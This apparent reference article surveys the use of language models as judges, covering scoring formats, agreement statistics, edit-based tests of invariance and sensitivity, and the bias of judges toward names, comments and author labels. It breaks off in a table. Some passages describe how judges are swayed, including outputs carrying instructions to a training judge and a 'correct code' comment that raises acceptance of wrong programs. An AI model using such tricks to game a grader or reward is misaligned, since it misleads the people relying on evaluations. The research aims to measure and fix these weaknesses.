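# Language models as judges of subtle quality, and their bias toward surface features

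## How language models are used to grade work

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of asking a large language model (LLM), called the judge, to score, rank, or pass or fail work. The work may be a student's proof, a legal opinion, a short story or the output of another language model. Human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is a poor test of work that can be good in many different ways.

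Several research groups tried using language models to grade work in early 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the idea popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which GPT-4 graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of text-generation papers using a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. That year, 43% used human evaluation and only 16% checked a judge against people.

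### One judgment, step by step

In the simplest case, the model gives one score to one answer. A program builds the prompt, the text given to the model, by inserting the question and the answer into a template. In their template, Zheng and colleagues instructed the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model had to write a short explanation first and then rate the answer from 1 to 10.

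The item to be graded is inserted into a prompt template, and the judge must grade it without any information the prompt leaves out. Such omissions can be deliberate. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, but is not told who or what wrote the candidate's solution.

Researchers often define their grading criteria loosely. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compared how three papers had judges rate the fluency of news summaries from SummEval, a well-known collection. SummEval's human graders were given a definition of fluency and scored five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. One paper gave its judge that definition but mixed it up with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to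 3, and the third gave no definition. All three then compared their judges with the same human grades. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is tidy, but it asks for a single number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so a reader who sees a 6 can't tell which of them was lacking.

If the prompt asks for reasoning, the judge writes it next. This reasoning can look like a check even when its conclusion comes from the answer under review, as in an early case from Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 had to compare two answers, $115 and $295, to a problem about a man buying books. The correct total was $280, which GPT-4 found when given the problem alone. As a judge, it correctly calculated the three parts of the bill as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295, copying the second answer's total, and declared that answer correct.

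Finally, the program has to find the score in the reply. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) took the last whole number and tried again, up to three times, if the reply did not end in one. Because a model normally picks its words partly at random, the same prompt may produce a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Some researchers therefore run the judge several times and average the scores.

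### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric-based judging

The procedure above is called pointwise judging, because the judge scores each piece of work on its own. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two pieces and picks the better one or declares a tie. In either format, researchers can also give the judge a reference answer, which is a trusted answer to compare the work against.

Each format has practical weaknesses. The number of comparisons in pairwise judging grows quickly, from 45 for ten essays to 4,950 for a hundred. Pairwise judging is also prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To counter this, Zheng and colleagues ran every pair twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Pointwise judging avoids both problems, but they warned that it may miss small differences between two particular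 answers. A ten-step scale is also coarse. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 separately score four answers to each question, exactly one of which was right. With one run per answer, about a fifth of the questions ended in a tie.

The choice between pairwise ranking and pointwise scoring usually depends on what the grade is for. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, points out that pairwise ranking suits collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits jobs that need an absolute mark. For example, a student who asks how good a proof is learns little from hearing that it beat another student's.

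Rubric-based judging gives the judge a written list of criteria, often with a scale. In one version, the rubric describes what each score looks like, and the judge picks the description that fits. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) compare this to a multiple-choice question in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. Another version splits quality into many small yes-or-no decisions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses this version. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). If a rubric has two positive criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, an answer that meets both but makes an error worth minus 4 earns 4 of the 8 available points.

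*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the HealthBench method to 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google shows above its search results. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, typically 12 per overview. About 29,000 described content that the overview should include, and about 12,000 described content that it should avoid. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request and was never asked to judge the overall quality of an overview.

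*Open Rubric System* (2026), a method for training models, combines these formats. It gives the judge criteria tailored to the differences between two answers, and the judge then compares the answers on one criterion at a time.

### Benchmarks, release checks and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models, and using a language model as a judge lets them include tasks without a single right answer. *LexRubric* (2026) uses a judge and a rubric to rank 18 models on open-ended legal work. Two of them, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Kimi K2.6, scored 51.30 and 48.91. A three-point bias toward Kimi K2.6's style would be enough to reverse their order.

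Companies also use judges to decide whether a model is fit for release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed the new model's behaviour in simulated situations. A separate judge, the older Claude Mythos 5, then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as deception of users and reckless use of tools. Anthropic cautions that the scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models. In a smaller check, a Claude grader rated how even-handedly the model responded to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides. Some firms also keep a judge running in live products to catch bad answers.

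The third use is training. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, but it cannot check an essay, so the score may come from a judge or from a reward model, which is a model trained on preference data to give such scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a pointwise judge that had to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 9. After seeing adversarial outputs in their first experiments, the researchers also added rules to the prompt against answers that contain instructions to the judge. A biased judge produces a wrong ranking in a benchmark, and in training it can make the model biased too.

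### What counts as a difference in quality

In each of these uses, someone wants to assess a particular quality, such as the soundness of an argument or the safety of medical advice. Social scientists call this quality the construct. To test whether a judge responds to the construct, researchers edit a text and check how the verdict changes. A surface edit changes names, length, formatting or wording without affecting the construct. A substantive edit makes the work better or worse on the construct. Below are three versions of an invented paragraph, where the construct is the soundness of the argument.

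| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Dr Okafor's clinic in Leeds began texting reminders to patients in March. Between February and April, missed appointments fell from 120 to 90 a month, and total bookings fell from 1,000 to 750. So patients were more likely to turn up than before. |
| Names changed | Dr Novak's clinic in Bristol began texting reminders to patients in March. Between February and April, missed appointments fell from 120 to 90 a month, and total bookings fell from 1,000 to 750. So patients were more likely to turn up than before. |
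| Argument repaired | Dr Okafor's clinic in Leeds began texting reminders to patients in March. Between February and April, missed appointments fell from 120 to 90 a month, and total bookings fell from 1,000 to 750. So patients were no more likely to turn up than before. |

Patients missed 12% of their appointments in February and 12% in April, which contradicts the original's conclusion. The second version changes the doctor and the city but keeps this error, so a good judge should give it the same grade as the original. The third version differs from the original only by the word "no", but its conclusion follows from the figures, so it deserves a better grade.

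The surface edit here changes more words than the substantive one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit's size does not determine whether it is surface or substantive. Changing two words about how many cases a claim covers can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. The kind of edit also depends on the quality being judged. Making chatty prose formal is a surface edit for a judge of how well the claims fit the evidence, but a substantive one for a judge of tone. Chen and colleagues define invariance as the share of surface edits after which a judge keeps its verdict, and sensitivity as the share of substantive edits after which it changes its verdict.

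The example also illustrates "subtle quality", meaning differences that a careful reader can find but that don't show up on a checklist of visible features. All three versions name a place, give figures, state a conclusion and have no spelling mistakes, so they would all pass such a checklist. To tell the third from the others, a reader has to divide 120 by 1,000 and 90 by 750. The difference can still matter a good deal, for example to a manager deciding whether to keep paying for the text messages.

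### Agreement, correlation and kappa

Most work has no known correct grade, so researchers usually compare a judge's grades with those given by people, ideally a panel whose members grade the same items independently. They measure the agreement in a few ways.

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties. That left 859 of the 1,343 votes in the comparison between GPT-4 and the experts, and many of the excluded votes probably concerned answers of similar quality. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. Agreement also rose with the gap between the competing models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones,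 so a high average may come largely from easy cases.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that two graders who never look at the work will still agree some of the time. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a teacher each pick the better essay in 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each had tossed a coin, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means their agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

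The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and a teacher each pass 90 of 100 essays and again agree on 80. By chance they would now be expected to agree on 82, with 81 from both passing the same essay (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 from both failing it (0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is about −0.11, although the raw agreement is still 80%. With these totals, all 80 agreements must be passes. The judge failed none of the essays the teacher failed, so it would not help a school find its weak essays.

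Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. Two sets of scores can have a correlation of 1 without ever matching, as when a judge gives every essay exactly two points more than the panel does. That difference doesn't affect a ranking, but in an exam with a pass mark it could pass essays that the panel would fail.

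It also matters what researchers correlate. In *LexRubric*, three legal experts scored model responses with the same rubrics as the judge, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings of the models. Averaging over many answers smooths out errors on individual ones, so a judge can rank the models correctly and still be unreliable at telling which of two answers is better.

Early studies relied heavily on correlation with human scores to justify using language models as judges. Chehbouni and colleagues object that human scores may be a weak standard, since studies often give their graders vague instructions or none. They also cite evidence that correlation can look artificially high when the human graders are very unsure. A judge's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agreed with each other.

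## Testing a judge with edits that should and should not change its verdict

Researchers can use surface and substantive edits to test a judge without knowing the right grade for any piece of work. They only need to know whether each edit should change the grade.

Software engineers have worked this way since the late 1990s and call it metamorphic testing. A programmer testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3, but can check that the function gives the same result for 1.3 and π − 1.3, since their sines are equal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea for language software in a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the answer, while its directional expectation tests make changes that should move the answer in a stated direction.

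*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed a stricter test. A contrast set is a group of slightly different texts, each with its correct answer, and a model passes only if it gets every answer right. The three versions of the clinic paragraph in the previous section would make a contrast set. A judge that called the argument unsound in all three would be right twice and still fail. The drawback is that someone has to establish the correct answer for every text.

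### Invariance and sensitivity as formulas

Chen and colleagues applied the two CheckList tests to judges. They write S for invariance and R for sensitivity. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the same text after an edit, then:

S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)], where T is a surface edit

R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], where T is a substantive edit

Pr stands for probability, which researchers estimate by counting. Suppose a judge sees 96 surface edits and keeps its verdict after 91 of them. S is then 91/96, or 0.948. Suppose it also sees 246 substantive edits and changes its verdict after 78 of them. R is then 78/246, or 0.317. Some of those 78 changes may be due to inconsistency, since the judge also changed its verdict after 5 surface edits, when it should not have. At the same rate, it would have changed about 13 of the 246 verdicts, so most of the 78 changes are probably real responses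 to the edits.

The table compares this judge with an ideal one and with two useless ones.

| Judge | Verdict kept after surface edits | Verdict changed after substantive edits | S | R | Average of S and R | Correct responses out of 342 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its verdict | 96 of 96 | 0 of 246 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 28% |
| Always changes its verdict | 0 of 96 | 246 of 246 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 72% |
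| Worked example | 91 of 96 | 78 of 246 | 0.948 | 0.317 | 0.63 | 49% |
| Ideal | 96 of 96 | 246 of 246 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

A judge that passes everything never changes its verdict, so it gets a perfect S without reading the text, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit gets a perfect R. The average of S and R is 0.50 for both, which hides their opposite faults. The same happens in less extreme cases. A judge with an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.35 misses most real changes, and one with the two values reversed reacts to most formatting changes, but both average 0.65. Counting correct responses over all the edits is worse, because the result depends on the mix of surface and substantive edits. Here it ranks the judge that always changes its verdict above the worked example. If there were 246 surface edits and 96 substantive ones, the judge that never changes its verdict would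 get the 72% instead.

A high S is also no evidence of a high R. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of S and R is possible by describing a judge that changes its verdict at random, with a different probability for each kind of edit. A real judge isn't told which kind of edit it faces, so if it changes verdicts at random, it does so equally often for both kinds, and its S and R add up to 1. The sum must exceed 1 before we can say that the judge tells the two kinds apart.

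The two scores also depend on how big a difference counts as a changed verdict. If a judge grades out of 10 and any difference between two grades counts, more edits of both kinds will register, so R rises and S falls. Requiring a gap of three points has the opposite effect. This can make a worse judge look better. Suppose judge A has an S of 0.70 and an R of 0.50, while judge B has an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.40. If a looser rule lowers B's S to 0.70 and raises its R to 0.65, B is the better judge at the same level of invariance, even though A had the higher R at first. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a numerical grade, applied their own cut-offs, and compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

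Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) found the trade-off in real data. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, they tested GPT-4-Turbo on 1,884 answers that they had made worse and 516 that they had changed harmlessly. When the judge had to explain itself and give a score, it kept its score for 71% of the harmless changes and changed it for 46% of the answers with planted factual errors. With a rubric, the figures were 96% and 27%. The rubric made the judge steadier but also made it miss more errors. The drop was smaller for reasoning errors, from 75% to 67%. Part of the drop may come from the scale, since the rubric version ran from 1 to 3 and left little room to mark down a small fault. A scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly. This study measured the sensitivity of judges two years before Chen and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, nobody had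 done so before them.

The formula for R counts any change of verdict, so a judge that rated a broken argument above the original would get the same credit as one that rated it below. A directional test fixes this by counting only changes in the expected direction.

### Scientific claims that outrun their evidence

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges respond when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They distinguish widening a claim's scope, so that it covers more cases, from strengthening its commitment, so that it expresses more certainty about the same cases. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for detecting exaggeration in research papers, instead gives each claim a single score for how far its wording exceeds the evidence.

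The examples in the next table are invented, and all start from the claim "During dry months, the method may have improved flow forecasts for some Alpine rivers." The last column shows how often each type of edit changed the verdict in the actual study, averaged over its seven judges.

| Kind of edit | What changes | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stronger quantifier | "... for all Alpine rivers" | 44.5% |
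| Scope | Neighbouring subject added | "... flow and water-quality forecasts ..." | 44.5% |
| Scope | One observation becomes a general fact | "... the method may improve ..." | 35.8% |
| Scope | Wider population | "... for some European rivers" | 29.9% |
| Strength | Condition removed | "The method may have improved ..." | 37.9% |
| Strength | Intensifier added | "... may have substantially improved ..." | 23.5% |
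| Strength | Hedge removed | "... the method improved ..." | 21.0% |
| Surface | Clauses reordered | "For some Alpine rivers, the method may have improved flow forecasts during dry months." | 8.4% |
| Surface | More formal wording | "... may have enhanced flow predictions ..." | 5.3% |
| Surface | Formatting | The same sentence in bold | 2.9% |

One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked things such as whether the facts and tone had stayed the same, and a third supplied the judges. People decided whether an edit made a claim too strong, because a model might miss the same problems as the judges. This had happened in an early version, which kept an edit only if the checking model agreed that it widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time writing that the claim had changed but that the change didn't matter.

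Three annotators reviewed all 478 sentence pairs, 288 with substantive edits and 190 with surface edits. They saw each pair in random order, with the evidence but without any sign of which sentence had been edited, and said which sentence, if either, claimed too much. They had to quote the words that went too far. On average, any two annotators agreed on 85% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.78. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement was below 0.75. They also dropped individual pairs if most annotators did not see the intended effect. This left the 246 substantive edits and 96 surface edits used in the worked example above.

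On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after nearly all the surface edits (S = 0.945) and changed it after fewer than a third of the substantive ones (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917, but it still missed more than two in five substantive edits. Llama 4 Scout, with an R of 0.093 and an S of 0.979, came close to never changing its verdict.

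The judges responded more often to widened scope (0.383) than to strengthened commitment (0.262). The difference of 0.121 had the same sign for all seven judges, though it was only 0.003 for one. It was slightly larger, at 0.125, on the pairs where all three annotators agreed. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference. Both kinds of edit typically changed the length by about 5%. Scope edits tended to lengthen the sentence, but the judges graded longer sentences slightly higher, which should have made scope edits harder to catch.

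The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would count anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The result was only just above 0.10, and resampling the data gave a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.19.

Chen and colleagues' explanation for the gap also fits the detailed results poorly. They expected judges to miss strength edits because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. But the judges caught removed conditions more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit, and they often missed added intensifiers, which are visible in the text. Removing a condition such as "during dry months" also arguably widens a claim's scope, since the claim then covers the whole year. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues tried a second grouping, which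 separated edits to explicit elements of scope from edits to words of certainty and degree. It accounted for 50% of the variation between types of edit, compared with 40% for the original grouping. The safest reading is that judges are poor at noticing changes to small words such as "may" and "substantially".

### Limits of the experiment

All seven judges are small, cheap or older models. They include Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. R varies so widely among them, from 0.093 to 0.561, that the average of 0.319 is a poor guide to a stronger model's R.

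The high S of 0.945 is also limited, because it covers changes to formatting, wording and word order but not length, which is one of the surface features most likely to sway a judge. The researchers had planned five types of surface edit, but they left out the two that made sentences longer because the annotators' agreement on those was too low, at 0.689 and 0.404. This was partly because the model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice", which sound like filler but add to what the sentence asserts. A filter removed most of these phrases, but the annotators still disagreed. One of them thought that an explanatory phrase, such as "the artificially designed particles" after "aerosols", changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did.

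Grading scales also caused problems. GLM-4.7-Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, so coarse grading may explain some of its insensitivity. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same sentence twice, the grades matched only 41% of the time. Applying a cut-off removed most of this variation, as its S of 0.917 shows. The judges were also only loosely matched on S. The two with the lowest R had the highest S, and they might have caught more at an S nearer 0.90.

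The annotators had an easier task than the judges because they saw the two versions of a claim side by side, where a missing "may" stands out. The judges graded each version separately, and R compares their two verdicts. Chen and colleagues did not have people grade the sentences one at a time, so there is no human R for the same task.

The result also covers only one construct. A judge that overlooks a missing hedge might still spot a gap in a proof or a dull ending to a story. The paper mentions four domains but reports only pooled results. According to the abstract, asking a model for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body lists that experiment as not run. The researchers also predict that combining several judges' votes would raise S and leave R unchanged, but they have not tested this.

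### Newer judges

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with both edits that should change their verdicts and edits that should not. On MT-Bench, the judges graded conversations from 1 to 10. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they decided whether a solution and its reasoning were correct. Each range in the table covers two runs, each with a different model writing the edits.

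| Judge | MT-Bench: verdict kept after harmless edits | MT-Bench: damage caught | GSM8K: verdict kept after harmless edits | GSM8K: damage caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.0–94.3% | 62.9–65.4% | 99.3% | 41.1–54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.8–88.3% | 65.4–68.9% | 99.4–99.7% | 48.6–67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2–97.6% | 47.4–53.0% | 96.1–96.4% | 9.2–10.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught damage on MT-Bench about twice as often as the average judge in Chen and colleagues' experiment caught overreaching claims. This comparison makes it look better than it should, because the possible MT-Bench edits included cutting off the end of an answer and replacing the answer with a refusal, which are far easier to see than a missing hedge. The MT-Bench scoring was also lenient. A one-point shift after a harmless edit did not count as a changed verdict, but any drop after a damaging edit counted as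 a catch. On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna judged 96% or 97% of the original solutions correctly but missed around half of the damaged ones. Some of these misses may be fair, since the possible edits include breaking a formatting rule, which does not make a calculation wrong.

The results also depend on which model writes the damaging edits. Replacing Qwen 3.8 Max with Kimi K3 as the writer raised GPT-5.6 Luna's catch rate on GSM8K from 41.1% to 54.9%, with the same types of edit. Across all the judges, the replacement changed the catch rate by an average of 7.5 points, but the rate of changed verdicts after harmless edits by only half a point. This kind of test therefore measures sensitivity much less reliably than invariance. Models also checked the meaning of the edits, whereas Chen and colleagues used human annotators.

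Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models as judges of records of AI agents at work. They edited some records to break the rubric and others to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 15 of the 16 records that satisfied the rubric, but only 11 of the 16 that broke it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were each right about 14 of the 16 that broke it. A difference of three records is too small to rank the judges, but it suggests that a stronger model is not automatically a more sensitive judge.

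Their other tests are even smaller, with about ten items each, and measure something slightly different from S and R. In one, they rewrote answers to security-related questions so that the correct verdict was reversed, and four judges gave the right verdict 50% of the time on average. On paraphrases of the same answers, which should not have affected the verdict, the average was 57.5%. The researchers compared each verdict with an expected grade, not with the judge's earlier verdict, so a judge that was wrong about the original could fail on the paraphrase by giving the same verdict again.

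A judge can pass an easy test that includes both planted errors and identical texts, yet be close to guessing on subtle differences. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of texts, showing each pair in both orders. The judges were almost perfect on 250 pairs in which one version contained a planted error, and on 50 pairs of identical texts. On 40 pairs in which one version was only slightly more idiomatic, they picked the better version both times in 20%, 27% and 38% of cases. Guessing at random each time would give 25%. The right answer may be debatable for some of these 40 pairs.

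### Flaws inside whole papers

A judge given a single sentence has little else to look at, but in a full research paper the faulty sentence is one of several hundred. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, took 133 accepted papers on AI and had GPT-4o-mini damage the logic of each in up to three ways: overstating a finding, adding a conclusion unsupported by any result, or weakening a result on which the conclusions relied. In one paper, a claim to beat certain earlier systems became a claim to beat all existing ones. Another set of edits changed only spelling, grammar, layout or the use of active and passive verbs.

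Several automatic reviewers, including versions built on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the original and edited papers. Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews on how many comments concerned soundness, how positive they were, and what score they gave. Damaging a paper's logic did not change any reviewer's results significantly more than harmless edits did on any of these measures. To check their method, they also applied it to an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the paper's score, and the difference was clear.

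The reviewers were also inconsistent when an edit should have made no difference. When GPT-4o-mini compared the points in a review of the original paper with those in a review of a harmlessly edited copy, the overlap ranged from 27% to 57%, depending on the reviewer. These systems therefore did badly both on edits that should change a review and on edits that should not. Their inconsistency also makes the main result less conclusive, because it could hide a small response to the flaws. Some of the flaws were disputable, too. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked did harm a paper's soundness, but their chance-corrected agreement was just 0.20. All of these reviewers also use models that are now well out of date.

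Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a similar weakness in two older models that reviewed 165 conference submissions. The authors' supposed affiliations had no effect on the scores, so a test only for bias toward famous institutions would have found no problem with either model. But the models caught only 12.1% of verified errors. A one-sentence instruction to verify the work raised this to 22.2%.

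### When the criterion changes or the test is wrong

Researchers can also keep the work the same and change the criterion the judge applies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues) used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and reversed the criterion for each. For example, a criterion that rewarded an answer for advising a visit to the doctor would be changed to reward it for not doing so. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. The judge may have reacted to how good the answer seemed overall and gave little weight to the criterion.

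An edit that is harmless under one criterion can matter under another, so a fixed list of edits will be wrong for some judges. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) instead uses Claude Opus 5 to read a judge's instructions and design edits to suit them. It then uses a panel of GPT-5.2 judgments to check whether each edit fits the criterion, whether the new text contains the edit, and whether the expected result follows. Only 57% of the planned cases passed all three checks. Without such checks, a tester could easily blame a judge for a fault in the edit.

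Ludwick and Hsiao also have some evidence that edit tests reflect how well a judge agrees with human labels. They ranked 11 judges by how often each gave the expected result on 165 cases about faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source. They then ranked the same judges by how well they distinguished summaries that people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.85. For 55 cases built with Dev and colleagues' harness, the correlation was only 0.10, so the strength of this relationship depends a lot on which edits the tester chooses.

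Some of the tests in *SANE* are still one-sided. One test adds an insult to a neutral text, and the judge passes as long as the toxicity score it gives does not fall by more than a small margin. A judge that gave every text the same score would pass, and only a separate check, such as whether the judge uses the full range of its scale, could detect this failure.

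## What happens when only the names change

The surface edits in Chen and colleagues' experiment did not change any names. Names can change in three ways. A writer can rename the characters and places in a text, a programmer can rename the variables and functions in a program, and a researcher can change what the judge is told about who produced the work.

Changing a name can make a work worse. Renaming a villain from Cain to Colin loses a Biblical allusion, and random variable names make a program harder to maintain even though it still runs. An author's name can also be useful evidence when a judge cannot check the work itself. The experiments on author labels avoid this problem by attaching different labels to the same work, so any consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the label.

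### Renamed variables and comments in code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 2,000 programs submitted to a contest site, half correct and half wrong, in five programming languages. They removed all the comments and then edited the programs in six ways that did not affect their behavior. One edit replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, another added an unused function, and the other four added comments. The judges saw the task and the program, reasoned about it, and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

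The table gives the results for Python. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs that the judge accepted, and the second is the share of wrong programs it accepted.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 79.7% / 36.5% | 64.2% / 19.3% | 49.0% / 16.5% |
| Variables renamed | 87.3% / 44.6% | 84.3% / 48.2% | 73.0% / 31.0% | 50.0% / 18.1% |
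| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 88.1% / 48.2% | 82.8% / 34.7% | 83.3% / 41.9% |
| Comment: written by an expert | 84.6% / 39.2% | 81.3% / 39.8% | 63.2% / 18.7% | 46.2% / 16.5% |
| Comment: written by a beginner | 79.6% / 29.0% | 76.0% / 32.2% | 53.2% / 13.2% | 49.5% / 15.1% |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 60.5% / 17.5% | 68.8% / 23.5% | 48.7% / 14.5% | 24.5% / 7.0% |
| Unused function added | 77.7% / 32.8% | 81.6% / 43.2% | 60.7% / 19.8% | 44.4% / 17.2% |

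Giving variables random names made most judges more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 31.0% of the wrong Python programs after the renaming, up from 19.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rate hardly changed. Across the general-purpose judges and all five languages, renaming raised the acceptance rate in 80% of the comparisons, and the average change, whether up or down, was 4.3 percentage points.

The table shows net changes, so a verdict that went from "incorrect" to "correct" cancels out one that went the opposite way. Claude's shift of 11.7 points therefore means that at least 11.7% of its verdicts on wrong programs changed, so its invariance (S) for this edit was at most 0.883.

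The judges could still tell correct programs from wrong ones nearly as well as before. The gap between Claude's acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs was 44.9 points with the original names and 42.0 with the random ones. Gemini's gap fell further, from 43.2 to 36.1. Most of the harm would therefore come where a fixed standard matters, for example if a company let a judge approve code automatically.

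Moon and colleagues varied the length of random-letter names in programs judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Single-letter names made the judge slightly harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication.

Renaming may also make the judge understand the program less well and miss the bug. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that models rely heavily on names to work out what code does. When they replaced a program's names with those of an unrelated program, the models' answers often shifted toward the unrelated program's purpose. The effect was smaller when the model could find the answer in nearby code. They tested comprehension, mostly with old models, but one of Moon and colleagues'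 examples fits the same explanation. In that example, the judge reasoned incorrectly about the program after the renaming. When a comment claimed correctness or expertise, the judge still reasoned soundly but gave a verdict that contradicted its reasoning.

A comment that said only "correct code" usually had a larger effect than the renaming. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance of correct Java programs from 19.7% to 54.8%, and of wrong ones from 9.9% to 41.0%. With the comment, CodeLlama 34B, a model specialised for programming, accepted all the correct Python programs and 98% of the wrong ones, though it accepted 79% of the wrong ones even without it.

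Comments saying that a beginner wrote the code and warning of likely mistakes made nearly all the judges harsher, while comments saying that an expert wrote it changed little, even though they guaranteed a correct solution. With the beginner comments, GPT-4o-mini's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 42.2% to 28.2%.

Comments that misdescribed the code did the most harm to the judging of correct programs, lowering GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. They are harder to classify because a false comment is a real fault that a human reviewer would want removed. But it does not stop the program from working, which was all the judges had to assess.

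Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases and reason through them before giving its verdict. The renaming then raised its acceptance of wrong programs by 7.4 points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on the unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. All the judges in this study date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may well follow code better.

### Stated authors and sources

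A comment about a beginner is part of the file under review, but other researchers leave the work untouched and put the label elsewhere in the prompt. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence such as "Response 1 was written by a human author" followed each pair, along with a contrasting sentence about the other response. The judge chose the better response and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

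Suppose a judge chooses Response 1 in 57 of 100 pairs when its author is labelled educated, and in 43 when its author is labelled uneducated. The shift is 14 percentage points in favour of "educated". The responses stay in the same order, so position bias cancels out. The paper describes this measure as the share of verdicts that change, but the figures in its tables are net differences, so the share that changed may be larger.

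| Label favoured if the shift is positive | Shift on factual answers | Shift on stories | Reasons that mention the label |
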